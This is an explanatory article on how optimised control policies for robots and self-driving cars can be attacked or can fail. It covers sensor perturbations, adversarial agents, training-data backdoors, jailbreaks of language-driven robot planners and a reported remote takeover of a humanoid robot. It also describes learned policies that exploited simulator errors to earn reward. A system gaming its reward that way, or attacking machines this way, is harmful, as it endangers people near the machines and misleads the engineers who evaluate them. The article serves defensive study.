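# Security weaknesses of optimised control policies in robots and self-driving cars

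## What a control policy is and where it can be attacked

A control policy is the rule that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. In a modern walking robot or self-driving car, the rule is often a neural network. Engineers optimise the network by changing its adjustable numbers until the machine scores well on average over many practice runs or recorded examples. A policy with a high average score may still make the machine fall or crash in an unusual situation, or when somebody makes a small, carefully chosen change to what it senses. According to *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), work on deliberate attacks against neural-network policies that learn by trial and error dates from early 2017. An accident, an attack that researchers stage in a simulator or laboratory, and a criminal's attack on a machine in ordinary use are different events, and evidence for one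 is weak evidence for another.

### The loop of sensing, deciding and acting

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked two policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The simpler policy has a simple control loop. At each step it receives 48 numbers. Three give the velocity the operator wants, three give the direction of gravity relative to the body, and six give the speed at which the body is moving and turning. The other 36 are the position, speed and last target of each of the 12 leg joints. The policy, a neural network, uses these numbers to compute 12 new joint targets. A conventional proportional-derivative (PD) controller then drives each motor towards its target, pushing harder the further the joint has to go and damping the movement as it speeds up. The legs move, the sensors read the new posture, and the loop repeats. This policy is blind to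 the terrain. The more capable one, which was used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition, also receives 208 samples of the height of the ground and a short history of joint movements.

A self-driving car's control loop is broadly similar. An end-to-end driving planner is a neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that receives camera images and a navigation command and outputs waypoints, the positions the car should occupy at fixed intervals over the next few seconds. A tracking controller works out the actions that would follow those waypoints and carries out only the first action. The network then plans again from the car's new position.

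The tracking controller is conventional. The vehicle in *Beyond Planning* (2026) takes throttle, brake and steering commands 20 times a second. In the simulated tests of *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), the controller takes the desired speed from the spacing of the waypoints, steers towards a point about 4 metres ahead, and brakes if the desired speed drops below 0.4 metres per second or the car exceeds the desired speed by more than 10%. None of these rules checks whether the path is sensible, so if the network plans a route through a parked lorry, a controller like this will try to follow it.

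### Policy, reward and return

The usual mathematical description of such a loop is the Markov decision process. Its *state* is everything about the machine and its surroundings that affects what happens next. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the policy through the sensors, and it may be incomplete or wrong. The *action* is what the policy outputs: joint targets for the robot, a path or pedal positions for the car. The *reward* is a number, given after each action, that scores the step. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that earns reward for getting closer to its destination and loses it for collisions. The *policy*, written π, maps observations to actions or to the probability of each action. P is the probability of each possible next state given the present state and action,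 and it includes the effects of friction, weight and the behaviour of traffic.

Expected return is the average total reward that a policy earns. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it as the mean of a discounted sum, which written out term by term is

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on without end. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the runs this policy could produce in this world, each weighted by its probability.

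That average can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one walking policy earns 100 points on 999 of 1,000 runs, then falls on the other and loses 500 points. Its expected return is 99.4. A more careful policy that never falls and earns 99 points every time has a lower expected return, so an optimiser will select the policy that falls. A heavier penalty would reverse the choice, but only if falls happen often enough in training for the penalty to affect the result.

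Engineers obtain policies in several ways. Optimal control starts from equations for the machine and computes the actions that minimise a stated cost. The textbook case is the linear-quadratic regulator, which *TakeAD* (2025) mentions as one of the usual ways to turn a planned path into pedal and steering commands. Control engineers judge such designs partly by their stability margins, meaning how far the real machine can depart from the equations before the loop becomes unstable. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, usually in simulation, and an algorithm shifts its parameters towards whatever earned more reward. Both ANYmal policies were trained this way. Imitation learning copies demonstrations. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that it remains the dominant way to train driving planners, with reinforcement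 learning in a lesser role. Plain imitation uses no reward and instead minimises the average distance between the network's output and what the human driver did. This is a different average, but it hides rare failures in the same way.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs a policy on recorded data. The tester compares the policy's plan with what the human driver did, and the plan has no effect on the next recorded frame. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road, each action affects what the policy senses next.

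A planner can follow the human path more closely and still drive worse. Zhang and colleagues let the planner VaVAM drive in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real driving recordings, and measured how far its plans lay from the human path. The median distance was 1.2 metres in runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in runs that VaVAM completed. Differences in speed or scenery between those runs may account for some of the gap, but a second test made a more direct comparison. The researchers smoothed the middle of each plan and left its end point alone. This changed the average distance of VaVAM's plans from the human path by about 3 centimetres, yet its closed-loop score, which combines route completion with collisions and comfort, rose from 23.1 to 39.6. Another planner, UniAD, improved from 27.8 to 37.3 even though smoothing moved its plans slightly further from the human path.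 The sample was small, at 34 scenes.

The same caution applies to attacks. A doctored image that changes the planned path in a recording may have no effect on the road if the next clean frame corrects the plan. A deviation too small to count in a recording may also grow over several seconds of driving. Closed-loop simulation can catch both cases, but Guan and colleagues point out that a simulator still differs from the real world.

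### The average case and the worst case

Ordinary training assumes a single world P and looks for the policy with the highest expected return in it:

$$\sup_{\pi} R(\pi,P)$$

The worst-case objective allows for a whole set of worlds, $\mathcal{P}$, which might include heavier loads, slippery floors or a gusting wind. It looks for the policy that does best in whichever of them suits it least:

$$\sup_{\pi}\,\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P)$$

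Here "sup" can be read as maximum and "inf" as minimum. *ADARL* (2025) credits this framework to work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, both from 2005. Grand-Clément describes it as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary picks the world. The quantity inside the sup and inf is still an average over the randomness that remains within the chosen world, so a robot running a policy that is optimal in this sense may still fall once in a thousand runs.

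In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a machine repeatedly comes to a fork with two possible actions. One leads to a good place worth 1 point and the other to a bad place worth nothing, and a hidden setting of the world determines which is which. A designer who trusts a single estimate of that setting will always choose the same action, and if the estimate is wrong, the machine never gets any points. Tossing a coin at every visit guarantees half the possible return in expectation. It is better to toss a coin only on the first visit and then always choose the action that the result has shown to be right. At γ = 0.9, the expected return is about 2.4 for constant coin-tossing and about 4.3 for the policy that learns from its first visit, out of a possible 4.7.

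The learning works because the adversary in this game must fix the setting before the start. An attacker who can watch the machine and change the disturbance at every step could trap a policy that settles so quickly. The formula also represents every disturbance as a change in P, the world's response. For an attack on the sensors, the minimum must instead be taken over the permitted changes to the observation.

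One reason people still optimise for the average is that the worst case can be hard to compute. Grand-Clément proves that for a general set of worlds, finding the worst case of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known fast method works in general. Efficient algorithms exist if the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in another, but this assumption can fail. A heavier load, for instance, affects every state at once.

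The other reason is that somebody has to choose the set. A set that is too small leaves out the disturbance that matters, while one that is too large may make standing still the best policy. Shi and colleagues dismiss a push of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot as uninformative, and they warn that too many attacks in training can make a robot over-cautious. They also noticed that the lowest return does not always mean the worst accident. Rewards for legged robots mostly measure performance such as how closely the robot keeps to the commanded speed, so an attacker who lowers the return may only make the robot walk badly without falling. They therefore penalised their adversary for every moment that the robot had not failed.

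### What an attacker wants and knows

When the adversary is a person rather than an abstraction, the set of allowed disturbances becomes part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The attacker may want to crash the car, slow its journey or send it to a place of their choosing. Behzadan and Munir add a budget, such as a limit on how many pixels the attacker may alter in each frame or how often they may do so. They also distinguish security from safety, arguing that an attacker who tampers with the sensor input of a driving policy that provably avoids collisions can still force it into one.

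The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one by an attacker with little or no knowledge, who may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For a control policy, the most valuable knowledge is the network's internal parameters, because an attacker can use them to calculate which small change to the input will shift the action most. Without them, the attacker has to experiment, or train a substitute network and hope that attacks that work on the substitute also work on the target. NIST defends white-box tests, despite their strong assumptions, as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary. They are a poor guide to what a stranger at the roadside could do. Only a minority of the attacks on learned driving policies in the survey by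 Demontis and colleagues worked under realistic black-box conditions, and researchers had tried few on an actual car.

### The points an attacker can reach

The easiest way to attack a **sensor** is through the scene. Anyone who can paint on the road, or leave a printed pattern where a camera will look, can change the observation without touching the car. Dazzling a camera with a laser or sending false satellite-positioning signals requires equipment and a position within sight or radio range. Observation attacks make small changes to what the policy senses, chosen to make it act badly. Several of the early ones that Behzadan and Munir review assume that the attacker can change individual pixels between camera and network, which requires access inside the machine. Some sensors are poor targets. Shi and colleagues left the robot's joint sensors alone because modern ones make negligible errors,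 and attacked its estimate of its own orientation, which can be quite inaccurate in normal use.

**Commands** can come from an attacker who holds the remote control or has corrupted the navigation software that issues them. These commands can look normal, since an attacker might search for a sequence of permitted speeds and turns that topples the robot. If a machine takes instructions in ordinary language, an attacker may need only permission to speak or type to it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety constraints, among the threats to robot planning.

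**Physical forces** require someone to be present to push the robot, put weight on it or make the floor slippery. They are also awkward to study, and Shi and colleagues applied their chosen pushes only in simulation, where they could control them. To make the motors do something other than what the policy chose, an attacker needs access to the electronics that drive them.

**Other agents** sharing the space, such as drivers or pedestrians, can cause a car to make a mistake through their behaviour alone. Behzadan and Munir cite their own experiment, in which moving obstacles on a road in sequence changed the path of a car controlled by a learned policy. Researchers can automate the search for such behaviour with an adversarial policy, a second agent trained to make the first one fail. It needs no access to the target's parameters, but training it usually takes a great many practice runs against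 the target or a copy.

Attacks on **training data** happen before the machine is deployed. The attacker needs to insert or alter examples, tamper with the reward signal, or supply a pre-trained model that others build on. If the reward depends on distance to a destination, false positioning signals during training are enough to corrupt it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. According to NIST, a backdoor attack requires control of some of the training data and, later, some of the input as well.

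The remaining target is the **computer itself**. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed how to take full control of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, from Bluetooth range with no pairing or password, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two separate ways to gain such control. These are ordinary software flaws, in the same category as a stolen password, and NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. An intruder with that much control could command the motors directly, without having to fool the policy.

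A break-in may still let an intruder copy the policy's parameters, which turns a black-box problem into a white-box one, or rewrite the observations before they reach the network. A software update can close a hole in the Bluetooth code, but a weakness in the policy lies in the behaviour that optimisation produced, so it remains even when every password is safe and every program runs as intended. Engineers have to retrain the policy or put some other safeguard around it.

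## Proofs that an optimal controller can be fragile

Optimisation can leave a weakness in a controller even when the equations are exact, the computed optimum is correct, and the system uses no neural network. Control theorists learned this in the 1970s from controllers simple enough to analyse by hand.

### The regulator, the filter and their combination

Engineers call the machine under control the plant. In a linear plant, the rate of change of the state is a weighted sum of the present state and the command, plus random disturbances:

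$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + \text{noise},\qquad y = Cx + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is a list of quantities such as positions and speeds, $u$ is the command, and $y$ is the list of sensor readings. $A$, $B$ and $C$ are tables of fixed numbers. Many machines behave roughly like this over a small range of motion.

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the average of $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$, a weighted sum of squares that grows as the state $x$ moves away from the target and as the command $u$ gets larger. The best command is $u=-Kx$, which multiplies each part of the state by a fixed number and adds up the results.

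The LQR needs the whole state, and most machines measure only part of it. A Kalman filter supplies the rest as a running estimate, $\hat x$. It moves the estimate forward with the model and the latest command, then corrects it in proportion to the gap between the actual sensor reading and the predicted one:

$$\dot{\hat x}=A\hat x+Bu+L(y-C\hat x)$$

The noisier the sensor, the smaller the correction $L$ should be. Feeding $\hat x$ to the regulator in place of $x$ gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, point out that an engineer can design the estimator and the regulator separately and still get a stable, globally optimal controller. That result holds for the plant as modelled, but the real plant always differs slightly from the model.

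### Gain margin and phase margin

The gain margin is the smallest change in gain that makes the loop unstable. If a motor pushes 10% harder than the model predicts for the same command, the gain has risen by 10%. The phase margin is the smallest lag that makes the loop unstable, measured in degrees of a cycle, so 60° is a sixth of a cycle.

An LQR that measures every state stays stable if the gain at each input falls to half its planned value or rises without limit, or if the phase lags by up to 60°. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) still relies on these margins for aircraft.

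The guarantee follows from simple geometry. The change in a sine wave's size and timing after one trip round the loop can be written as a complex number, $\ell$. With the usual sign convention, the loop is on the edge of instability if $\ell=-1$ at some frequency, because the wave then sustains itself. For an LQR, optimality implies the return-difference inequality, $|1+\ell|\ge 1$, at every frequency, so $\ell$ is always at least 1 away from −1. Where the wave returns at its original size, $\ell$ must therefore be at least 60° away from −1. Where $\ell$ is real and negative, it must be −2 or less, so halving the gain could bring it to −1, while raising the gain only moves it further away.

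Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, credit the gain result for simultaneous changes at every input to P. K. Wong's 1975 master's thesis at MIT, and the phase result to work by Safonov and Michael Athans a year later. In their account, researchers were asking about such guarantees because theorists had high hopes for LQG, but its first realistic applications went badly. In one classified study, an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft was also disappointing. Safonov and Fan blame these results on too little attention to stability margins. It remained unclear whether any of the LQR's guarantees held for LQG.

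### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, showed that it inherits none. His plant has two states and one sensor:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+mu+w,\qquad y=x_1+v$$

Without control, both states grow exponentially. The same random disturbance $w$, of intensity σ, acts on both states, and the sensor noise $v$ has intensity 1. The designer assumes that the actuator gain $m$ is exactly 1. The controller must minimise the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$.

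The optimal command is $u=-f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2)$, with $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$. The optimal filter multiplies the difference between the actual and predicted sensor readings by $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$ and adds the result to the rate of change of each estimate.

Now let the true $m$ drift away from 1 while the filter goes on computing with 1. The whole loop has four variables, two real and two estimated, and its stability depends on the roots of a polynomial $s^4+a_3s^3+a_2s^2+a_1s+a_0$. Disturbances die away only if every root has a negative real part. Two of the coefficients depend on $m$:

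$$a_1=d+f-4+2(m-1)df,\qquad a_0=1+(1-m)df$$

Stability requires both to be positive, and $a_0$ is positive only if

$$m<1+\frac{1}{df}$$

With $q=\sigma=1$, both $f$ and $d$ equal $2+\sqrt5$, so $df$ is about 17.94 and the limit is 1.056. **An actuator about 5.6% stronger than expected makes the optimal controller unstable.** Raising $q$ or $\sigma$ increases $df$ and shrinks the margin towards zero. Doyle remarked that designers had often seen such increases as a way to make a design less sensitive.

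There is also a lower limit on $m$. Stability requires $a_1$ to be positive, which gives $m>0.875$, but this is not sufficient, because a pair of complex roots of a fourth-degree polynomial can become unstable while every coefficient is still positive. The full Routh–Hurwitz test also requires $a_3a_2a_1>a_1^2+a_3^2a_0$. With $a_3$ about 4.47 and $a_2$ equal to 7, this condition fails once $m$ drops below about 0.92. An actuator that is too weak therefore causes a growing oscillation, whereas one that is too strong causes a growing drift without oscillation.

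Adding the filter removes the guarantee. An LQR uses the true state, so its next command directly reflects the effect of an over-strong push. The LQG controller uses an estimate that is partly a prediction made with the wrong $m$, so the error reaches its commands late and distorted, and those commands feed it back into the plant.

### Skogestad's reply

Sigurd Skogestad, a control engineer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, took up the example in an undated letter to Doyle. He observed that engineers now use LQG almost everywhere, repackaged as model predictive control, which recomputes an optimal plan at every step. Yet he saw little mention of poor margins. Perhaps, he suggested, bad cases are rare when the engineer chooses reasonable weights. He then recomputed the margins of several controllers on Doyle's plant, all with $q=1$ where that weight applies:

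| Controller | Lowest stable gain | Highest stable gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG, Doyle's noise, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9.0° |
| LQG, Doyle's noise, σ = 10¹² | 0.904 | 1.0000002 | 18.4° |
| LQG, noise on $x_2$ only, σ = 1 | 0.908 | 1.08 | 9.2° |
| LQG, noise on $x_2$ only, σ = 10⁶ | 0.517 | 6.05 | 51.1° |
| LQG, noise on $x_2$ only, σ = 10¹² | 0.474 | 167 | 61.4° |
| LQR, both states measured | 0.471 | no limit | 61.8° |
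| PID | 0.333 | no limit | 46.1° |

Skogestad thought the example's most unusual feature was that one disturbance enters both states at once. With that assumption, no choice of weights helps much. Even as $q$ and σ approach zero, $df$ only falls to 16, which puts the upper limit at 1.0625. If the disturbance enters through $x_2$ alone, the LQG controller can recover nearly all of the LQR's margins.

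The table also shows that moving the noise does not restore the margins by itself. At σ = 1 they are about as bad as before, and they recover only when the designer assumes an enormous disturbance in the filter design. If the real disturbance is ordinary, the resulting controller is no longer optimal for it. Doyle had suggested a similar approach at the end of his own paper, adding fictitious noise to the filter design.

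The last row is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Skogestad tuned it with his standard recipe and was surprised by how well it worked. It is very robust to errors in gain but less so to errors in timing. Because the PID loop reacts much faster than Doyle's fragile LQG controller, an extra delay of only 0.077 time units makes it unstable, compared with 0.132 for Doyle's.

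Doyle proved that minimising an average cost on an exact model does not, by itself, guarantee any stability margin. His result does not show that optimal controllers are usually fragile, because it relies on a single plant with an unusual noise model. He concluded that LQG designers must test the margins of each design, as designers using more classical methods already did.

### Fragility outside the textbook example

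However, poor margins do occur in serious engineering. MacMillan and McCuller designed controllers for a mirror-alignment loop in LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, where the controller's own noise can hide faint signals. Every LQG design had a phase margin below 10°, while the usual minimum is 30°. They considered this unacceptable because the detector's optics and mechanics drift during operation. They found the problem with an ordinary margin check on a model of the detector, so the hardware was never at risk.

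Skogestad also doubted Doyle's remark that similar counterexamples are easy to build for plants that are stable without control. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives such a counterexample for a controller that acts in discrete time steps, as digital controllers do. The plant is stable on its own, but as the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort shrink together, the optimal loop becomes arbitrarily sensitive to an error in the actuator gain.

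The LQR's guarantee is also weaker in discrete time. In another of their examples, the controller measures every state, yet a fractional gain increase of $2\sqrt\sigma$ is enough to destabilise the system. Here σ is the penalty on control effort, so at σ = 0.0001 an increase of 2% is enough.

Other changes to the problem have similar effects. *Discounted LQR* (2025) applies a discount factor to the regulator's cost. In one example, the optimal controller fails to stabilise the plant only when the discount factor is between 0.02 and 0.12. These values are very low, so the example matters more for theory than for ordinary practice. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) finds that the standard LQR margins do not automatically carry over when the controller must also obey hard safety constraints, and offers a separate design method with certified margins.

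### H-infinity control

Control theorists responded by putting robustness into the objective. An LQG controller minimises the $\mathcal H_2$ norm, which measures the total noise that gets through the loop across all frequencies. A tall, narrow peak at one frequency adds little to that total, but a small modelling error at that frequency can destabilise the loop. $\mathcal H_\infty$ ("H-infinity") control instead minimises the height of the highest peak. This is a worst-case objective, in which an adversary can choose any disturbance of limited energy.

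Safonov and Fan trace a game-theoretic version to Mageirou and Ho in 1977, and George Zames brought the $\mathcal H_\infty$ formulation into control theory in 1981. A year later Doyle introduced the structured singular value, a measure of how much simultaneous error in several places a loop can tolerate. He had already shown that testing one loop at a time, with the others held at their planned values, can miss a dangerous combination of errors. Testing a legged robot's 12 joint motors separately can miss such combinations too.

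MacMillan and McCuller combined the two objectives for LIGO by keeping the LQG cost but allowing only controllers whose peak amplification stayed below a chosen bound. The phase margin, in radians, is then at least about one divided by the bound, so a bound of 1.27 gives a margin of at least roughly 45°. They reached margins of about that size, but noise increased. Even so, their calculations suggest that such a controller could match the phase margin of LIGO's hand-tuned one while reducing the loss of observing range caused by this loop's noise by a factor of ten.

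The method still requires someone to decide which peak matters. MacMillan and McCuller warn that swapping one norm for the other, with the same signals and weights, neither improves robustness nor solves the noise problem.

### The price of robustness

A controller designed for the worst case usually performs worse under ordinary conditions. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, worked out how much worse for linear plants with every state measured. Their plant receives both random noise and a disturbance from an adversary, who knows the state and the noise up to the present moment. The adversary incurs a penalty λ for each unit of disturbance energy. When λ is very high, attacks are negligible and the best controller is the ordinary LQR. As λ falls, the best controller becomes more defensive, and below some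 value of λ no controller can keep the cost finite.

The price of robustness is the extra cost that the defensive controller incurs when no adversary is present. For large enough λ, and leaving out factors that depend on other features of the plant, it lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{s^2\eta^2}{\lambda^2}\;\lesssim\;\text{extra cost}\;\lesssim\;\frac{s^2}{\lambda^2\,\nu}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the ordinary noise. Controllability, ν, measures how strongly the actuators can move the plant in the direction where they have least influence, and η measures how strongly disturbances can excite the plant under ordinary LQR control. The upper bound is large when ν is small, and the lower bound is large when η is large.

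In simulations of a simple plant in which one variable drives another, Lee and colleagues found that weakening the link between the two increased the performance lost to robustness. They also tested several controllers on a linearised model of a Boeing 747. Under purely random noise, the $\mathcal H_2$ controller performed best, with the adversarially robust one close behind. When the disturbance also had a slowly varying average, the robust controller beat the $\mathcal H_2$, $\mathcal H_\infty$ and mixed designs. On this model, robustness therefore sacrificed fairly little performance under random noise and helped against a disturbance that was not adversarial.

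A follow-up, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), adds imperfect sensing. It shows that protection also reduces ordinary performance more when the sensors provide little information about part of the state, or when the control loop is already close to instability. The loss is greater still when weak actuators are combined with uninformative sensors. In one example, a controller balances a pole using a camera fixed on a single point of the pole. The lower the point, the less information the image provides about the pole's motion, and the more ordinary performance the designer must give up for the same protection.

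These bounds are better for comparing designs than for predicting a particular machine's performance. In a one-variable example from the 2023 paper, the lower bound stayed close to the true value, but the upper bound exceeded it by several orders of magnitude. The theory also covers only linear plants and adversaries with limited energy. A walking robot is far from linear because its feet strike the ground, and a single hard shove may have more effect than its average energy suggests.

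### Learning a fragile controller from data

So far the designer has known the plant's equations. If a controller has to be learned from recorded runs, fragility also raises the amount of data it takes. The 2026 work by Lee and colleagues proves a lower bound on the extra cost of a learned controller compared with the optimal one. For one unknown number and $N$ recorded runs, once $N$ is large enough, the bound is

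$$\text{extra cost}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{H}{F\,N}$$

$H$ is the sensitivity of the cost to an error in estimating the unknown number, and $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much each run reveals about that number. In the worst case over plants close to the one in question, the bound applies to any algorithm that turns such data into a stabilising linear controller, even if the controller is given a history of past observations.

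In a discrete-time relative of Doyle's example, the unknown number is the actuator gain, and σ is both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. As σ shrinks, $H$ grows in proportion to $\sigma^{-3/2}$ while $F$ approaches a constant, so making σ a hundred times smaller multiplies the data needed by a thousand. The optimal score barely changes, so a designer who looks only at that score would not see the problem. A better sensor makes learning harder here because it goes with a more aggressive controller, which makes the loop sensitive.

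Lee and colleagues call the example contrived and offer no immediate physical application, but they point out that similar sensitivity appears in plants that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Adding fictitious noise to the design helps here too, though it reduces performance somewhat once data are plentiful.

### Highly optimized tolerance

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson later proposed that something similar happens in optimised systems generally. They argued that systems designed for high performance under expected disturbances cope well with those, but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

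The main example is a model forest on a grid. Each square is either empty or holds a tree, and a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. Sparks fall more often in some places than in others. Arranging the trees to maximise the average number that survive produces dense blocks separated by thin firebreaks, with more firebreaks where sparks are common. The forest does well as long as sparks fall in the expected pattern, but if the pattern changes or a firebreak has a gap, a single spark can destroy a large number of trees. Fire sizes in the model follow a power law, so very large fires are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve.

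The model shows that the effect is possible. For evidence about real systems, Carlson and Doyle compared a related model with the sizes of wildfires, web files and code words in data compression, and found a good match. But many other mechanisms also produce power laws, so the match is weak evidence that optimisation was the cause. For wildfires, the power law itself is in doubt. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) tested records of US wildfires and ruled out a pure power law.

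Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) argued more fundamentally, in *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion*, that the catastrophes in the original forest model came from optimising the average yield. They solved the model mathematically, then changed the objective to give large losses extra weight. The forest that was optimal under this objective was much less likely to have disastrously large fires. However, this risk-averse design accounts only for the sparks the designer expects, so the forest may still burn badly if sparks start falling elsewhere.

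## How training for a score in simulation adds weaknesses

The designer in Doyle's example had equations for the plant and could compute the optimum exactly. A learned policy instead comes from a search for a high score, usually in a simulator, and that search adds weaknesses that can make a machine fail even without an attacker.

### Rare crashes in an average score

Consider two invented driving policies, with a penalty of 1,000 points for a crash. Policy A earns 95 points a trip before crash penalties and crashes once in 100,000 trips. Policy B drives a little faster, earns 96 points and crashes once in 2,000 trips. Their expected returns are

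$$A:\; 95-\frac{1000}{100{,}000}=94.99,\qquad B:\; 96-\frac{1000}{2000}=95.5$$

The optimiser picks B even though B crashes 50 times as often. At this penalty, one extra point per trip outweighs 49 extra crashes per 100,000 trips.

A heavier penalty would reverse the choice, as it would for the walking policy that fell once in 1,000 runs. Here the penalty must be more than about 2,041 points per crash. To work out that threshold, the engineer needs both policies' crash rates, and measuring rates this low takes many trips. Training has the same problem because policy B has a 61% chance of completing a batch of 1,000 practice trips without a crash, and it then looks better than A whatever the penalty.

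Discounting further weakens the penalty for a crash. If a policy takes 50 actions a second and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a crash four seconds ahead counts for only about 13% of its full penalty.

### Errors in the simulator

So far the scores have been correct. A simulator's scores contain errors, and a search for the highest score tends to find policies that the errors favour. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers and ξ for the physical properties of a world, such as its masses, friction and delays. $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the expected return of that policy in that world. Nobody can train in every possible world, so the optimiser uses the average over $n$ sampled ones, $\hat J_n(\theta)$. The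 bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right]-\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]\;\ge\;0$$

The first term is the best score the optimiser finds, averaged over all the samples it might have drawn. The second is the best true score any policy can reach.

The inequality holds even if the errors are unbiased, meaning that $\hat J_n$ is correct on average for each policy. In any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy, because that policy is one of the candidates. Averaged over all samples, that policy's score equals its true value, so the average highest score is at least that value.

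Suppose two policies each deserve a score of 50, but the simulator scores each one either 10 points too high or 10 too low, independently and with equal probability. The optimiser picks the policy with the higher score. That score is 60 three times in four, when at least one policy is overrated, and 40 otherwise, so it averages 55. With ten such policies the average is almost 60, and a neural network can represent vastly more than ten policies.

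An inflated score is harmless in this example because both choices are equally good, but it does harm when the error rewards behaviour that fails on the real machine. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in a small four-legged robot. In early experiments, policies earned high rewards by jittering the feet very fast, which pushed the simulated robot forward but did not move the real one. To fix this, the researchers sent rapid commands to the simulated motors and adjusted the softness and damping of the foot contacts until the robot no longer slid.

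They later trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tried ten on the robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the one that scored best in simulation came sixth on the robot. Each policy had a single ten-minute trial, and some robots got tangled in their cable, so the ranking on the robot is rough. Even so, choosing the top scorer in simulation would have meant choosing a mediocre policy.

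Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, found a similar loophole with a robotic fish. Their fast fluid model computes thrust from the speed of the tail at that instant:

$$F\propto(A\cdot 2\pi f)^2$$

Here $A$ is the size of the stroke and $f$ its frequency, so halving one and doubling the other leaves the thrust unchanged. A policy that controlled the motor directly settled on a tiny, fast flutter, whereas a real fish uses large strokes that shed vortices. Limiting the motor speed did not help, because the policy could reach the same speed with even smaller, more frequent strokes. The researchers never ran the flutter on the physical robot fish, so its failure there is expected but untested.

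They solved this by letting the policy set only the shape and rhythm of a smooth stroke, and by capping the frequency to stay within the range where they had fitted the fluid model to real swimming. The policy came within 5 centimetres of a stationary target in 11 of 22 trials in an outdoor pool, even though the simulated motor was nearly 150 times too stiff. A simulator can evidently be quite inaccurate and still be useful, provided the policy cannot exploit the errors.

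Contact between objects is a common source of large simulation errors. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a robot that put a can down correctly, after which the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one physics step while the robot was not touching it. That error counted against the policy, but if such errors earned reward, training would favour policies that trigger them.

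Some researchers now replace the physics equations with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies for an ANYmal robot inside such networks, then ran them in a conventional physics simulator. Some policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 runs inside the network but in all 80 runs in the physics simulator. The recording that Singh used to train new networks contains no falls, so those networks had little chance to learn what leads to one.

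More accurate prediction was not enough to fix this. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of a published network. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced failing policies. Singh built the physics model by hand and used no real robot, so these results show a gap between two simulators. They also do not show whether a policy exploited an error or was only harmed by it.

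### How domain randomisation works

The usual protection is domain randomisation. At the start of each practice run, the simulator draws new physical properties from chosen ranges, and the optimiser maximises the average return over the draws. For the fish, Maloney and colleagues varied the mass of the head and body by up to 5%, the stiffness and damping of the tail by 15% and the fluid coefficients by 20%. They also measured the sensor noise on the hardware and rounded it up, so that the simulated noise was never lower than the noise in the pool.

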